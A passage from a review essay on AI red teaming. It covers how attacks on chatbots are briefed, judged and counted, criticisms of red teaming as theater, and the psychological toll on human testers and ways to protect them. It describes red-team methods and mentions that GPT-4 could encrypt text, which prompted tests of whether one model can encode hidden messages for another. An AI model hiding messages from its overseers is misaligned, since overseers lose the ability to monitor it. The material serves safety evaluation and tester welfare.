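Researchers at Google tried to control coverage more closely. *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) reports on 8,360 conversations that 225 testers held with one of Google's chatbots in January 2024. Participants spent 1,614 hours on the attacks and 1,622 hours judging the conversations, so a developer that budgets only for attacking may need twice as much time as it planned.

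A computer assembled each set of instructions from up to five parts: the rule to break, how aggressive to be, what kind of user to imitate, the topic, and sometimes a demographic group to target. For example, one tester had to be highly adversarial, pretend to be looking for information, and get the chatbot to help with something physically dangerous. Testers chose the topic themselves but had to commit to it before they began. Google paid them for their time, at or above the local living wage, so they had no reason to rush.

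Two people then judged each conversation and explained their ratings in writing. If the two ratings were at least two steps apart on a four-point scale, a third person read both explanations and gave another rating. Medical professionals judged the medical conversations, and fact-checkers judged those on public affairs. When an attack targeted a group, such as Black women, the judges usually belonged to that group.

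This matching affected the results. Judges from the targeted group decided that the chatbot had broken the rule in 45% of cases. For other judges, the paper gives 30% in its text and 39% in its main table. The 39% figure fits the rates for each type of harm better. For hate speech, the rate was 50% among judges from the group and 41% among others. For stereotypes, the rates were 44% and 41%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Members of the group were more likely to notice indirect references and supposedly positive stereotypes.

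Whether attackers belonged to the targeted group made no clear difference. They got the chatbot to break the assigned rule in 26% of conversations when they did and 29% when they didn't. A developer that can recruit only a few people from an affected group should probably ask them to judge conversations rather than attack the chatbot. A higher rate of complaints doesn't prove that they are right, but they are better placed than outsiders to know what an insult means.

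The structured instructions steered testers towards the intended subjects, which were mostly racism, gender stereotypes and medicine. Weidinger and colleagues compared samples of these testers' conversations with samples from Anthropic's testers and from the 2023 DEF CON event. The Anthropic and DEF CON testers had more freedom but didn't cover a wider range of subjects. Anthropic's testers concentrated on crime and sexual fiction, and DEF CON's on passwords, personal data and how the models had been trained. The comparison isn't a controlled experiment, since the models, the people and the dates all differed.

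None of the three matched what users complained about. Of 3,165 sampled conversations that users had flagged, 426 concerned image analysis or software. STAR had none on those subjects, and the other two had 12 between them. Google's testers couldn't upload documents, which may be part of the reason. A developer with an existing product should look at its users' complaints before writing a briefing.

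STAR has other limits. All the participants lived in the United States and wrote in English. A person can follow only about five instructions at once, and a specialist may do worse when a computer chooses the task. Weidinger and colleagues suggest that experts treat the instructions as a starting point.

Judges still disagreed fairly often, partly because the rules were unclear. Some thought a story containing stereotypes broke the rule, and others thought it merely described prejudice. Some blamed the attacker when the chatbot gave in after a long argument. A developer could settle many of these cases by having a few people judge 50 conversations and discuss their disagreements, then adding the answers to the briefing.

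### How the wording of instructions changes the result

Feffer and colleagues' 2026 study of 228 exercises and methods identified 13 ways in which instructions and their settings differ, including length, time limits and whether they define harm. The researchers took five sets of instructions that organisations had written for people, including Anthropic's from 2022. An AI model rewrote each set for three areas of harm at three levels of detail, making 45 versions. An AI attacker used each version to produce 100 attacks, which the researchers sent to each of five target models. Of the 22,500 attempts, 20,812 gave usable results, and another AI model judged whether each had succeeded.

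| Feature of the instructions | Share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| How precisely they named the harm | Broad 18.3%, medium 16.1%, precise 17.3% |
| Length | Short 18.0%, medium 14.9%, long 19.2% |
| Examples of harm | With 21.7%, without 14.4% |
| Definition of harm | With 15.1%, without 18.7% |

The most precise instructions worked best for psychological harm, with a success rate of 22.7%, but worst for physical harm. Against GLM-5.2, a well-defended target, the success rate for physical harm fell from 13.9% with broad instructions to 5.3% with the most precise, probably because naming a severe danger made the model refuse. Instruction length had the strongest statistical effect, but its direction is less clear than the table suggests. After the researchers adjusted for other differences, short instructions did better than long ones.

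The evidence on examples and definitions is weaker. The researchers deliberately varied the area of harm and the level of detail, but whether a version had examples or definitions depended on which of the five originals it came from. Some other feature of those originals might explain the difference. The main patterns reappeared when the team repeated the work with a more capable model as the attacker and as a target.

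All of the attackers were AI models, so the study doesn't show how people would respond. Earlier psychological research makes it likely that wording affects people too, but perhaps in other ways. Feffer and colleagues suggest that a formal definition of harm may trigger an AI model's refusal. A paid human tester is unlikely to refuse for that reason and may need the definition to know what counts as harm, so this result doesn't justify deleting definitions from a briefing. Examples may help people as well, but they could also lead everyone to copy the same idea.

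A developer could test how a briefing affects human testers fairly cheaply, by giving each half of a group a different briefing and comparing what they find. The developer should compare the range of problems as well as the success rate, since 40 versions of one fault are less useful than ten different faults.

Instructions also matter to outside readers, because when a company reports few harmful answers, the model may be safe or the briefing may have sent testers in the wrong direction. Feffer and colleagues recommend publishing the instructions, or at least describing their main features if publishing them would help criminals.

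### Deciding whether an attack worked

Developers often use software to judge whether an attack succeeded, and different programs give different answers. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on red teaming. Only five had developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Most of the others borrowed a definition or relied on the one built into their judging program.

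The researchers then ran eight automated judges on identical answers from two older models. For one type of attack, a human judge counted 4.2% of attacks on the first model and 5.0% on the second as successful, a difference that could be due to chance. The automated judges' figures ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, and which model looked more vulnerable depended on the judge used.

Some of these were plain mistakes, such as when one program flagged refusals because they mentioned bombs. Others reflected differences of opinion. When a model answered a request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates, two judges flagged it for violence and two treated it as a parody. The choice of pass mark also affected the results. On one five-point scale, counting scores of 3 and above gave a success rate of 4.6%, while counting only the top score gave 1.3%.

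Wan and colleagues ask separately whether the model did what the request asked and whether the answer could cause harm, two questions that people often combine. A report form could include both. The pirate story arguably answers the request but would deceive nobody. Weapon instructions with a mistake might also be harmless as written, but the researchers still counted such answers as failures because the subject was so serious.

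Human judges also have limits, and the human figures here came from one person, who could tell whether code would work but might accept an invented fact about an unfamiliar country. The researchers recommend checking an automated judge against a small set of human ratings and noting what the raters know about the subject. A company that changes its judge between two releases should also run the new judge on the old answers. Otherwise it can't tell whether a change in scores came from the model or the judge.

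### Duplicates and easy targets

A large number of attacks can contain few distinct ideas. About 50 of Anthropic's crowdworkers produced roughly 80% of the data. Some reused a fill-in-the-blank request for insults and changed only the words in the blanks, because Mechanical Turk paid them by the set and this was the fastest way to finish one. Anthropic checked and found that its most prolific workers hadn't distorted the main results. The repetition would matter more to a developer relying on 38,961 attacks to reveal new kinds of harm.

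The simplest check is to group similar attacks and count the groups. A vendor that reports 5,000 successful attacks should also be able to report how many different faults those attacks revealed. Reading 20 attacks by each of the busiest testers will usually reveal a template.

Quotas similarly influence which subjects testers choose. A tester who must submit 20 successful attacks a day will ask for offensive jokes rather than spend three hours on a difficult safeguard. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) examined six well-known exercises and found that crowds with limited time tended to concentrate on areas where attacks succeeded easily. Harder areas might remain untested.

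This appears in the results as a high success rate in two or three categories and almost nothing elsewhere. But a category may also be empty because testers found the material upsetting and avoided it. Anthropic encouraged people to choose topics within their own tolerance for such material, and its data contains relatively little about child abuse or self-harm. By recording failed attempts and the time spent on each subject, the developer can find out which subjects testers neglected and assign someone to them. STAR assigns rules at random, so testers can't avoid the difficult ones.

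### Work written by AI

Contractors may also hand in work that an AI model wrote. For *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects and obtained internal documents. The projects involved rating and improving ChatGPT's answers, and Cox doesn't report on red teaming. Two of the contractors said people had lost their jobs for using AI, and one said it happened all the time. Another admitted using AI and shared an apparent termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of the work. Two of the three worked for Mercor, which told Cox that its contracts ban the practice and that it removes anyone it catches.

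The rules for reviewers show how difficult it is to prove that a contractor used AI. Reviewers can't use AI-detection software, because it is unreliable, and must judge the overall pattern of someone's work. Warning signs include repeated words, typical AI punctuation and very fast completion. Reviewers must not tell contractors what made them suspicious, since that would help others hide their use of AI. This secrecy makes sense as a way of catching people, but it also means that someone wrongly suspected for using dashes can't answer the accusation.

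Developers have better evidence than punctuation for judging whether a tester copied an attack. If testers work in the developer's own interface, it can record every message and the time between them. A real attack usually includes failed attempts and changes of direction, whereas a copied one may arrive complete. The developer can also ask the tester to explain the attack in a five-minute call or try a variation on it. The developer should make these checks before any dismissal.

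An AI-written attack is still useful if it exposes a real fault, although the developer could probably have produced it more cheaply itself. AI-written severity ratings do more damage, because the developer was paying for a person's judgement and may now use the ratings to check another AI.

One contractor who had worked for several AI companies told Cox they had chosen answers at random or deliberately picked the worst. A developer can detect this by including a few conversations whose correct rating is obvious and by having a second person rate a sample.

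### Findings nobody acts on

A careful report is wasted if nobody has the job of responding to it. Sometimes the company has good reason not to act, because the fault has disappeared in a later version or because the tester and the company disagree about what is acceptable. For example, a political scientist might want a chatbot to refuse all requests for campaign slogans, while the company regards slogans as ordinary writing. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that such disagreements occur.

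A tester who gets no reply can't tell whether the developer decided against fixing a problem or forgot about it. The 2024 paper by Feffer and colleagues lists questions for organisers, including who is in charge of the repair, how anyone will check that it worked, and who is accountable. A developer can answer these in a shared spreadsheet that records an owner, a decision, a reason and a retest date for every serious finding. Hiring more testers won't help if half of those findings still have no owner a week before launch.

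To an outsider, the clearest sign that a company didn't act on testers' findings is the same fault appearing in the next release. A published account that lists the subjects tested but no resulting change is weaker evidence, since the company may have kept the details private for safety.

### Is it "security theater"?

Security theater means measures that make people feel safer without protecting them much. Feffer and colleagues applied the term narrowly to AI red teaming in 2024. They accepted that companies may use red teaming effectively in private, but they objected to presenting it as an answer to every possible risk when its public definitions are so vague. They thought this did more to calm regulators than to solve anything.

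Their complaint was justified at the time. The six exercises they studied had different goals and methods, and only three had led to the publication of specific harmful examples. There was no standard for what a company should disclose. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* had already identified one cause in 2022: publishing the results can embarrass the organisation.

But testing has changed products. OpenAI built its voice detector partly because of what testers reported. After testers found that GPT-4 could encrypt and decrypt text, OpenAI built tests of whether one model could encode a message for another to read. The automated tests based on DALL-E 3 testers' prompts checked that the system refused or safely rewrote requests for prohibited pictures. SecureBio's work in 2026 led OpenAI to replace a variant of GPT-6.2 Astra before release.

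Most of these examples come from OpenAI, which could choose which successes to publish. They don't show how many serious findings OpenAI did not act on, or whether its own staff would soon have found the same faults. The SecureBio case is more persuasive because SecureBio described it in its own report.

Another criticism is that the testing is too narrow. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that most efforts concentrate on technical flaws in models and that red teaming is only a small part of what safety requires. A company might test a chatbot's refusals thoroughly and never notice that its app shows one customer's files to another. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), which draws on Microsoft's experience, acknowledges the scepticism about current efforts and recommends imitating real attacks on the complete system. This is a reason to give at least some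 testers the finished product, even if others test the model alone.

Calling red teaming theater seems unfair when a campaign led to documented repairs. The criticism is fair when a company announces that "more than 100 experts" tested a model without explaining what they looked for and what the company changed. Ahmad and colleagues, writing for OpenAI, agree that red teaming can't stand alone and call for thresholds set by someone outside the company. Even without an outside body, a developer could list the findings that would delay the launch before testing begins, and publish that list with the results.

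## What harmful content does to testers

A red-teamer testing whether a chatbot will write racist propaganda has to pose as a racist, coax the propaganda out of the model, save the exact wording, rate how harmful it is, and repeat the process. Researchers know little about how this work affects people. Gillespie and colleagues found so few studies that they turned to research on content moderators, who decide which posts a social media company should remove. Some moderators have developed post-traumatic stress disorder, whose symptoms include nightmares and unwanted memories, and some have sued their employers. Red-teamers see much of the same kind of material, but they have to prompt a model to produce it.

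### How attacking differs from moderating

Red-teamers help create the harmful material they assess, unlike moderators, who judge what strangers have made. Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues call this interactional labour in *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025). The tester plays a malicious role, imagines what harm could follow, draws harmful material out of the model, documents it, and repeats the process. They argue that taking part carries mental health risks beyond those of seeing the material.

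Playing a role can take a lot of preparation. *AURA* (Zhang, Amores and colleagues, 2024) quotes a red-teamer who read white supremacist blogs to learn how their writers talk, then discussed the material with the team. Other testers have to imagine being vulnerable. Gillespie and colleagues give the example of posing as someone with a history of eating disorders who asks for diet advice. A tester who has had an eating disorder might do this very well but feel worse afterwards.

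Pendse and colleagues are particularly concerned about moral injury, which is lasting guilt or shame from doing, witnessing or failing to prevent something that violates one's own values. It doesn't require fear. A tester who gets a chatbot to encourage suicide may not be frightened by the answer, but may wonder what sort of person knows how to get it. One red-teamer quoted by Gillespie and colleagues wrote, "The more sinister your imagination, the better your work." A tester who believes that could take every success as evidence that something is wrong with their character.

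Some moderators have similar doubts. Pendse and colleagues cite research in which moderators felt that being able to do the job meant something was wrong with them. Moderation is also worse than red teaming in some respects. A moderator may screen thousands of graphic images or videos in a day, some showing real people being hurt. A tester working with a text chatbot might see a handful of bad answers in an hour, describing things that never happened. So red teaming may be harmful in a different way from moderation without being more harmful.

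### Soldiers, slaughterhouses and virtual reality

Pendse and colleagues collected no new data. They argue mainly by comparing testers with other people who take part in harm, and some of the comparisons are closer than others.

American veterans who killed someone in war had more PTSD symptoms than other veterans, after researchers adjusted for demographic differences and for how much violence each person had experienced. That suggests that doing something terrible adds to the effect of seeing it, as the argument about red-teamers assumes. But soldiers who killed may also have been in the worst fighting, which a questionnaire doesn't fully measure. Killing is also real and irreversible, whereas a red-teamer hurts nobody. The research on veterans is a good reason to look for an extra effect among red-teamers, but we can't use it to estimate how large that effect would be.

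Slaughterhouse workers are a closer match in one way, because their killing is lawful, repetitive, paid work. They have PTSD symptoms, intrusive thoughts, and higher rates of depression and anxiety. Here too, the victims are real. The work can also be dangerous and badly paid, which could account for some of the depression.

In the virtual-reality experiment, Mel Slater and colleagues recreated Stanley Milgram's 1963 study of obedience, in which an experimenter tells people to give a learner stronger and stronger electric shocks for wrong answers. Participants knew the learner was a computer character, but they still showed physical signs of stress and anxiety. Stress also rose, though by less, in participants who never saw or heard the learner and communicated with her only by text.

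If the same pattern holds for red teaming, testing a text chatbot should be less stressful than testing a video generator or a talking assistant. But the experiment measured stress while people were giving the shocks, which is different from moral injury. The shocks also helped nobody, whereas red-teamers can believe that their work will protect people.

Acting may be the best comparison to red-teaming, because actors speak cruel or frightening lines knowing that nobody will come to harm. Pendse and colleagues describe actors who played patients with depression or worsening cancer for medical trainees to practise with, and began to notice similar symptoms in their own lives. Other actors had nightmares about their characters' traumas or mistook a character's thoughts for their own. Gillespie and colleagues mention undercover police officers, who sometimes experience a "loss of self". These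 accounts make it plausible that a role can affect someone who knows it is only a role, but they don't show how often this happens.

### The KAIST experiment

In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) studied people who, unlike those described above, were testing an AI model. The team, mostly from the South Korean university KAIST, worked with 20 students and graduates of universities outside Seoul. Such people face a stereotype that they are less able than graduates of the capital's prestigious universities, and their own universities have an insulting name, *jibangdae*. Each participant had 45 minutes to get a chatbot, usually ChatGPT, to express this prejudice. Together, the participants made 82 attempts and judged 52 successful.

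Participants filled in the same questionnaires immediately before and after the task.

| What the questionnaire measured | Change | Effect size (Cohen's d) |
|---|---|---|
| Distress at that moment | Rose | 1.08 |
| Negative emotions | Rose | 1.00 |
| Expecting others to judge them by the stereotype | Rose | 0.71 |
| Regard for their own group | Fell | 0.47 |
| Personal self-esteem | No clear change | Not significant |
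| Positive emotions | No clear change | Not significant |

Cohen's d compares the average change with how much the change varied from person to person. Researchers usually call 0.8 or more a large effect. A d of 1.08 suggests that distress rose in roughly 17 of the 20 people, if the changes followed a bell curve. Their distress wasn't necessarily severe, because a small rise that nearly everyone shares also produces a large d. The fall in regard for the group only just reached statistical significance, so it could be due to chance. With only 20 people, the study could also have missed a small drop in personal self-esteem.

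Five participants reacted in ways that worried the researchers, who recommended follow-up support. One had a pounding heart and began to accept the chatbot's insults instead of disputing them. Two felt hurt and tense, as if their future might not turn out well, and two others felt drained and ashamed.

One participant said an insult from a chatbot can be worse than one from a stranger online. A model learns from enormous amounts of human writing, so it felt to her as though the whole world was saying what people usually keep to themselves. A moderator can at least dismiss a hateful post as one person's opinion.

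Yet 14 of the 20 said 45 minutes was too short and were disappointed to stop, although one person asked to finish ten minutes early. Many had mixed feelings. One was hurt by the answers but proud of a complete attack, and another was angry at having succeeded too well. A tester's wish to continue is therefore poor evidence that the work does no harm. Kim and colleagues suggest that participants may have protected their self-esteem by seeing the work as a way to help others like them.

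Some of the discomfort came from writing the attacks, as the idea of interactional labour would predict. One participant felt guilty about inventing stories based on other people's experiences of discrimination. Another, whose attacks all failed, was ashamed of having repeatedly tried to make ChatGPT agree that people like him were inferior. A developer that counted only harmful outputs would miss his distress.

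The experiment had no control group, so it can't show how much of the distress came from attacking and how much from reading the answers. A second group who only read the same answers would have tested the argument about interactional labour directly. Some of the distress may also have come from doing a hard, unfamiliar task under time pressure. Participants rated their effort at 8.4 out of 10, and those who found the task more frustrating tended to have larger rises in negative emotion.

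The results may not apply to most red teaming, since these participants were testing for prejudice against themselves. A tester who asks for phishing emails would probably react less strongly. But the researchers had excluded applicants with signs of trauma and watched the rest for distress, so similar people working alone at home might feel worse. Participants completed the final questionnaire straight after the task, and nobody measured how they felt a week later.

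### What red-teamers say about their work

Interviews are better than a single session at showing what the job is like over months, though they can't establish what caused a person's symptoms. Between June and August 2023, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 67 and interviewed 22 people who moderated content, labelled data or red-teamed AI systems. Only nine of those surveyed were red-teamers, and only four of the nine did nothing else, so the effects of red teaming are hard to separate from those of moderation.

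The researchers found moral injury, poor sleep, intrusive thoughts and constant watchfulness for danger. They concluded that the better people were at red-teaming a model, the worse they could feel about themselves for making it produce harmful output. One survey respondent described the work as "scarring [their] brain for money". Another could no longer watch programmes or listen to podcasts that involved severe violence or crimes against children. The paper doesn't say whether these two were red-teamers or moderators.

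One red-teamer liked working from a prepared list of prompts because it was reassuring to think, "okay, I didn't come up with this." This is a small piece of evidence for moral injury. The prepared prompts would still produce harmful answers, so the relief must have come from not having written the attack.

The average ratings from the 67 people were less alarming than the quotations. They rated their sleep between fair and good, and nightmares and intrusive thoughts were rare, at 2.56 on a seven-point frequency scale. Sleep tended to be worse among people who spent more hours a week on harmful content, and among those who worked on it for longer at a stretch. Red-teamers typically worked on it in shorter stretches than most of the group, about an hour and a half a day, and for fewer hours, 15 a week compared with 30 to 40 for most of the group. However, their role was new in 2023, and they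 expected their workload to grow.

Zhang and colleagues later asked 14 workers to vote on whether the team's findings were accurate. Moral injury was among the three findings the workers agreed with least. They agreed much more strongly that producing or analysing harmful content causes psychological and physical symptoms. Only one of the 14 described themselves as an AI tester, and that person was a volunteer. Moral injury might therefore still fit red-teamers, even if moderators reject the description.

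Pendse and colleagues rely heavily on this research but go beyond its figures. They list nightmares and PTSD symptoms among the things red-teamers report, without mentioning that nightmares were rare in the survey. Jina Suh of Microsoft Research is an author of that paper, of *AURA* and of the essay by Gillespie and colleagues, so agreement among the three is less convincing than agreement among three separate teams would be.

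For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who worked in or close to red teaming, two of them at firms that test other companies' systems. Most of the participants' companies offered no formal psychological support. One of the two outsourced red-teamers said his company might give some guidance in meetings, but people had to look after their own mental health. Another interviewee felt partly to blame for colleagues' mental harm and said everyone just tried to stay strong.

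Some of the strain in these interviews did not come from harmful content. The other outsourced red-teamer felt outnumbered by the engineers defending the system, and his boss hinted that the testers should let the engineers win. A tester in that position has to produce disturbing material and then watch the company ignore it. Ren and colleagues conclude that testing generative AI carries more severe psychological risks than testing traditional software. They are probably right, since ordinary software rarely produces graphic violence, but they didn't interview software testers for comparison.

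In the best-known personal account, published in The Boston Globe in January 2024, Evan Selinger, a philosophy professor, and Brenda Leong, a lawyer who specialises in AI, described their own red-teaming. Pendse and colleagues quote their description of a dead face hanging by its hair from someone's hand, an image they expected to remember for far too long. The Boston public radio station WBUR (2024) introduced an interview with them by saying that the work could be "grueling and traumatic" and that some red-teamers were asking for more support.

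### Anthropic's happier crowdworkers

By contrast, Ganguli and colleagues report, from surveys and informal feedback, that the crowdworkers who attacked Anthropic's models in 2022 enjoyed the task and had no significant negative emotions.

The published figures come from the follow-up task, in which workers read and judged transcripts of other people's attacks on a model, not from the attackers themselves. Fifteen people from the freelance site Upwork returned 49 questionnaires, rating ten feelings from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("very").

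| Feeling after reviewing transcripts | Average rating (0–4) |
|---|---|
| Attentive | 1.73 |
| Active | 1.33 |
| Inspired | 0.92 |
| Upset | 0.31 |
| Ashamed | 0.24 |
| Afraid | 0.24 |

These are low scores for distress, and one reviewer commented that the tasks were "so fun". The scores are useful evidence that reading harmful text from a chatbot, in good conditions, doesn't upset most people very much. They are much weaker evidence about moral injury, since the reviewers hadn't written the attacks. Anthropic regarded reviewing as potentially the riskier job, because reviewers had to read whatever other people had produced, while attackers chose their own subjects. The theory of interactional labour would suggest the opposite. Both views could be right, because choosing the subject may protect a tester even if writing the attack does harm.

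The survey has other weaknesses. Anthropic's researchers sent it by hand through a chat channel shared with the workers, and the replies were sporadic. People who hated the work may have left or ignored the survey, and those who stayed had a reason to sound cheerful to the people paying them. The reviewers could also preview a transcript and skip it. Most of the attackers worked through Mechanical Turk, and there are no published scores for them.

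Differences in the tasks and questionnaires could explain why Anthropic's results differ from the KAIST results. The KAIST participants' attacks dealt with a prejudice against themselves, while Anthropic's attackers could avoid anything they found painful. The KAIST researchers also asked the same questions before and after the task, so they could detect a rise in distress even among people who were enjoying themselves. Anthropic asked only how people felt after the work. Neither result is necessarily typical of a campaign in which paid testers must spend weeks on a subject they didn't choose.

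### Why freelancers may be more at risk

Most of the people in the workplace interviews had the backing of an employer or a university. There is no comparable research on gig testers, so the argument that they are at greater risk rests mainly on their working conditions and on what happened to moderators.

One of those conditions is isolation. According to Pendse and colleagues, Ruth Spence and colleagues found that moderators who talked to their colleagues had less distress, while those who used mental health services did not clearly have less. This comparison could understate how much the services help, since people may seek them out because they feel bad. A gig tester working at home may have no colleagues to talk to, or only strangers in a chat channel. Family members are an imperfect substitute. One worker told Zhang and colleagues that seeking comfort at home was like giving loved ones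 "second-hand smoke".

Secrecy adds to this isolation and tends to hide the results of the work. Some people in *AURA* kept going by learning what they had achieved, such as how many children they had helped to save. A gig tester who never hears what became of a report has less to ease the guilt.

Independent contractors usually get no health insurance or sick pay from the company they work for, which makes treatment harder to afford. Pendse and colleagues cite the case of a moderator whose insurance wouldn't cover a psychiatrist's appointment and who asked colleagues with permanent jobs to help her pay for it. On-site help from a company may not be open to everyone. One person interviewed for *AURA* said that well-being sessions "are not for vendors", apparently meaning contract staff.

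A gig tester can, in theory, refuse a task likely to be upsetting. But a platform can stop offering someone work without giving a reason, so a tester who needs the money may accept the task and say nothing. Monitoring software that counts a pause as idle time also discourages testers from taking a break after a disturbing answer. Gillespie and colleagues point out that salaried employees may not be free to refuse red teaming either, but an employee who refuses one assignment usually still gets paid that month.

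Unpleasant work can end up with people who have little power to refuse it. In the interviews in China, a woman at an e-commerce company told Ren and colleagues that managers had gradually moved the testing of AI-generated pornography from men to women. A male colleague had said that the work affected his sex life, and managers thought women were less likely to quit. This is largely one person's account of one company, but a developer that lets testers opt out of a subject should still check who ends up testing it instead.

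Freelancing has some advantages too. Someone who red-teams for three hours a week between other jobs will see far less harmful content than an employee who does it every day, and can leave without giving notice. But a freelancer can also work for several platforms at once. Someone could work a reasonable 12 hours a week for each of three platforms without any of them knowing that the total was 36.

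### What nobody has measured

The biggest gap in the research is that nobody has followed a group of red-teamers for six months to see whether early distress fades, stays the same or builds up. Moral injury is by definition lasting, but the only before-and-after measurements cover 45 minutes, and the interviews and surveys record how people felt at one point. Research on moderators gives some reason to worry, since their symptoms can continue long after the work ends. Some people do get used to the content, but one worker in *AURA* thought that becoming hardened clouded their judgement, so even successful adaptation could make someone worse at the job.

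There is also no reliable figure for how many gig testers suffer harm. The KAIST figure of five in 20 cannot be assumed to apply to them, and neither can the near-zero rate that Anthropic's survey might suggest. A lack of complaints is weak evidence that testers are unharmed. When organisers of red-teaming events said that nobody had used the on-call therapists, Gillespie and colleagues replied that people may need help but not ask for it, for example because of stigma.

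Automation could raise or lower the risk. Programs now make many of the routine attacks, which should spare people some repetition. Pendse and colleagues fear that human testers will then get the material that automated tools handle badly, and that this material will be stranger and more disturbing. Voice models may bring another problem, because moderators often protect themselves by turning off the sound, which voice testers can't do.

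Existing methods are enough for a useful study of how harmful content affects testers. Researchers could give a few hundred gig testers a standard questionnaire before their first task and again after one, three and six months, and compare their answers with those of people doing ordinary labelling work on the same platform. They would have to keep contacting testers who quit, since those who suffered most are probably the most likely to leave. Vendors already have the names, the hours and the type of content each person worked on, so the main obstacle is getting the vendors' permission. Without such a study, a developer can tell recruits what reactions other testers have had, but not how likely those reactions are.

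## Protecting testers from harm

Developers don't need to know exactly how many testers suffer harm before taking precautions. They can describe the content before anyone accepts the job, screen applicants, let testers choose which subjects to work on and limit their hours. Testers should also be able to stop without losing pay, talk about the work afterwards and get counselling later if they need it.

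### The KAIST procedure

Kim and colleagues at KAIST, whose participants provoked chatbots into insulting people like themselves, published an unusually full account of such precautions, which they planned with a certified counselling psychologist. Their recruitment notice warned of offensive content about applicants' education, and 117 people expressed interest. The researchers then used a questionnaire to screen for symptoms of trauma and excluded the seven people who reported signs of hyperarousal, such as disturbed sleep or constant watchfulness. Those seven received information about counselling. The researchers chose 20 participants from the rest.

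Before each session, a researcher explained the consent form aloud, and only people who agreed again took part. Each session took place by video call, lasted two to two and a half hours and paid $38. Researchers trained in counselling psychology watched for distress and could end the session. Participants could pause or leave at any time and still receive the full payment.

After 45 minutes of attacks, participants rested for at least five minutes with a guided breathing video, which the paper calls optional in one place and mandatory in another. They then had an interview and a debriefing, in which the researchers explained the experiment's purpose and told them discomfort was a natural reaction. For a week afterwards they could contact a free counselling service. Nobody reported lasting distress.

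Even with these precautions, distress rose sharply and five of the 20 had worrying reactions. Without a control group, we can't tell whether they prevented something worse. The last questionnaire also came before the break, so nobody measured whether the breathing exercise or the debriefing helped. The study does show that a careful procedure is practical for 20 people.

### Telling people what they will see

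A good warning gives people a real choice, but its writers and readers want different things from it. For *Worker Discretion Advised*, Qian, Suh and colleagues (2025) held one-hour design sessions with 11 crowdworkers, 15 task designers (the analysts and researchers who commission the tasks) and three representatives of two crowdsourcing platforms. All dealt with work such as labelling harmful content, moderation or red teaming. The researchers showed them mock-ups of warnings and filters and asked how to improve them. They kept the groups apart so that workers could speak freely.

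Workers wanted specific warnings. One wanted to know what the images in a task would contain, and another had abandoned a task because its content was too "brutal". But some cared more about whether a task was fun or well paid than about warnings.

Several task designers feared that a detailed warning would deter workers. One predicted that most workers would turn on a filter for sensitive content, leaving too few people to complete a study. Another thought a responsible designer should describe the task accurately before worrying about how many people would take part.

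The study didn't test whether specific warnings reduce the number of applicants. A vendor could find out by advertising the same job with a vague warning and a detailed one, then comparing how many people apply and how many leave early. The detailed version might save money if it deters people who would otherwise quit after training.

Platforms find disclosure hard for practical reasons. People disagree about what "sensitive" means. One task designer thought it meant private information about workers, while another thought of subjects like cyberbullying, which upset people who have experienced them. A platform representative said ratings of severity also vary between cultures. Filtering tasks by subject would require a large collection of accurately labelled tasks, and tight production deadlines leave little time to review each one.

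Platforms have commercial reasons too. Task designers are their customers, and one disliked being "scanned or judged", so a strict platform could lose business to a lax one. Another platform representative acknowledged that asking workers to opt in to sensitive content "gives the company or the employer some cover". An opt-in box can protect the platform from complaints without telling workers much.

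Red teaming is especially hard to describe in advance because nobody knows exactly what the model will produce. A developer can still run a small trial and tell testers how often bad answers appear. One platform representative suggested a similar approach, such as telling workers they have a 1 in 100 chance of seeing a certain kind of content. The warning should also describe the role the tester will play, for example, "You will pose as someone who wants to hurt a partner, for about three hours a week. Roughly one answer in ten describes an injury. There are no images."

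It is unclear whether warnings reduce distress. According to Qian and colleagues' review of earlier research, which mostly concerned social media, people generally like warnings but their effectiveness is disputed. Some warnings may increase anxiety beforehand, particularly in people who have experienced trauma. The better argument for disclosure is that people have a right to know what they are agreeing to. Writing a disclosure takes a developer a few hours and may deter some applicants.

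The design sessions are better evidence of what people want than of what works. Of the 26 workers and task designers, 21 came through personal referrals, and the study probably missed people who had left because the work was too upsetting. All participants lived in the US, the UK or the EU, so their views may not match those of crowdworkers in Kenya.

### Screening and choosing subjects

Screening is meant to keep the people at greatest risk away from the work, but there is little evidence that it does. All five KAIST participants who had worrying reactions had passed the trauma questionnaire. The questionnaire may still have protected the seven people it ruled out, but there is no way to tell because they never did the task.

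At the same rate, a vendor with 500 applicants would turn away about 30. The questionnaire costs little, but the answers are private medical information that the vendor must protect. Applicants who need the money also have a reason to hide their symptoms. Strict screening may exclude people whose own experience, such as with an eating disorder, makes them good at the job. A developer could let applicants score their own questionnaires in private and ask for a different subject without giving a reason.

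A vendor learns little about what someone can tolerate from their general consent to "sensitive content". Amazon's Mechanical Turk lets task designers restrict a job to workers with an adult-content qualification, and Prolific has a "sensitive content" setting to which researchers can add keywords. Some of the workers Qian and colleagues interviewed wanted to block particular subjects, while others preferred to judge each task because a filter might leave them with less work. One worker thought some exposure to explicit content was almost unavoidable but, having been harmed by racist material, would expect a platform to enforce a refusal to see it.

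People don't always know their limits in advance. One worker realised only after seeing a violent fight that they never wanted another task in which somebody got hurt. Others had grown used to harmful content, which could make them poor judges of its effects on them. It makes sense to ask testers again about their choices after the first session and whenever the subject changes.

Letting testers refuse particular subjects leaves that work to fewer people. If a campaign needs 120 hours of testing on self-harm, each tester spends two hours on the subject when 60 people agree to do it, but ten hours when only 12 agree. The developer may need to recruit more people or accept less testing.

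A platform representative suggested reserving self-harm tasks for experts, arguing that people in fields like counter-terrorism are better prepared for disturbing material. That is plausible, but experience with such material doesn't make someone immune to it. Using only experts would also reduce the variety of testers, which some task designers considered essential.

### Limiting exposure and letting people stop

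KAIST limited the attacks to 45 minutes, but no study has compared session lengths among red-teamers, so no limit is proven safe. The best evidence for a limit is still *AURA*'s finding that people who spent longer on harmful content tended to sleep worse. The developer should set the limit itself because testers may want to carry on even when the work is upsetting them.

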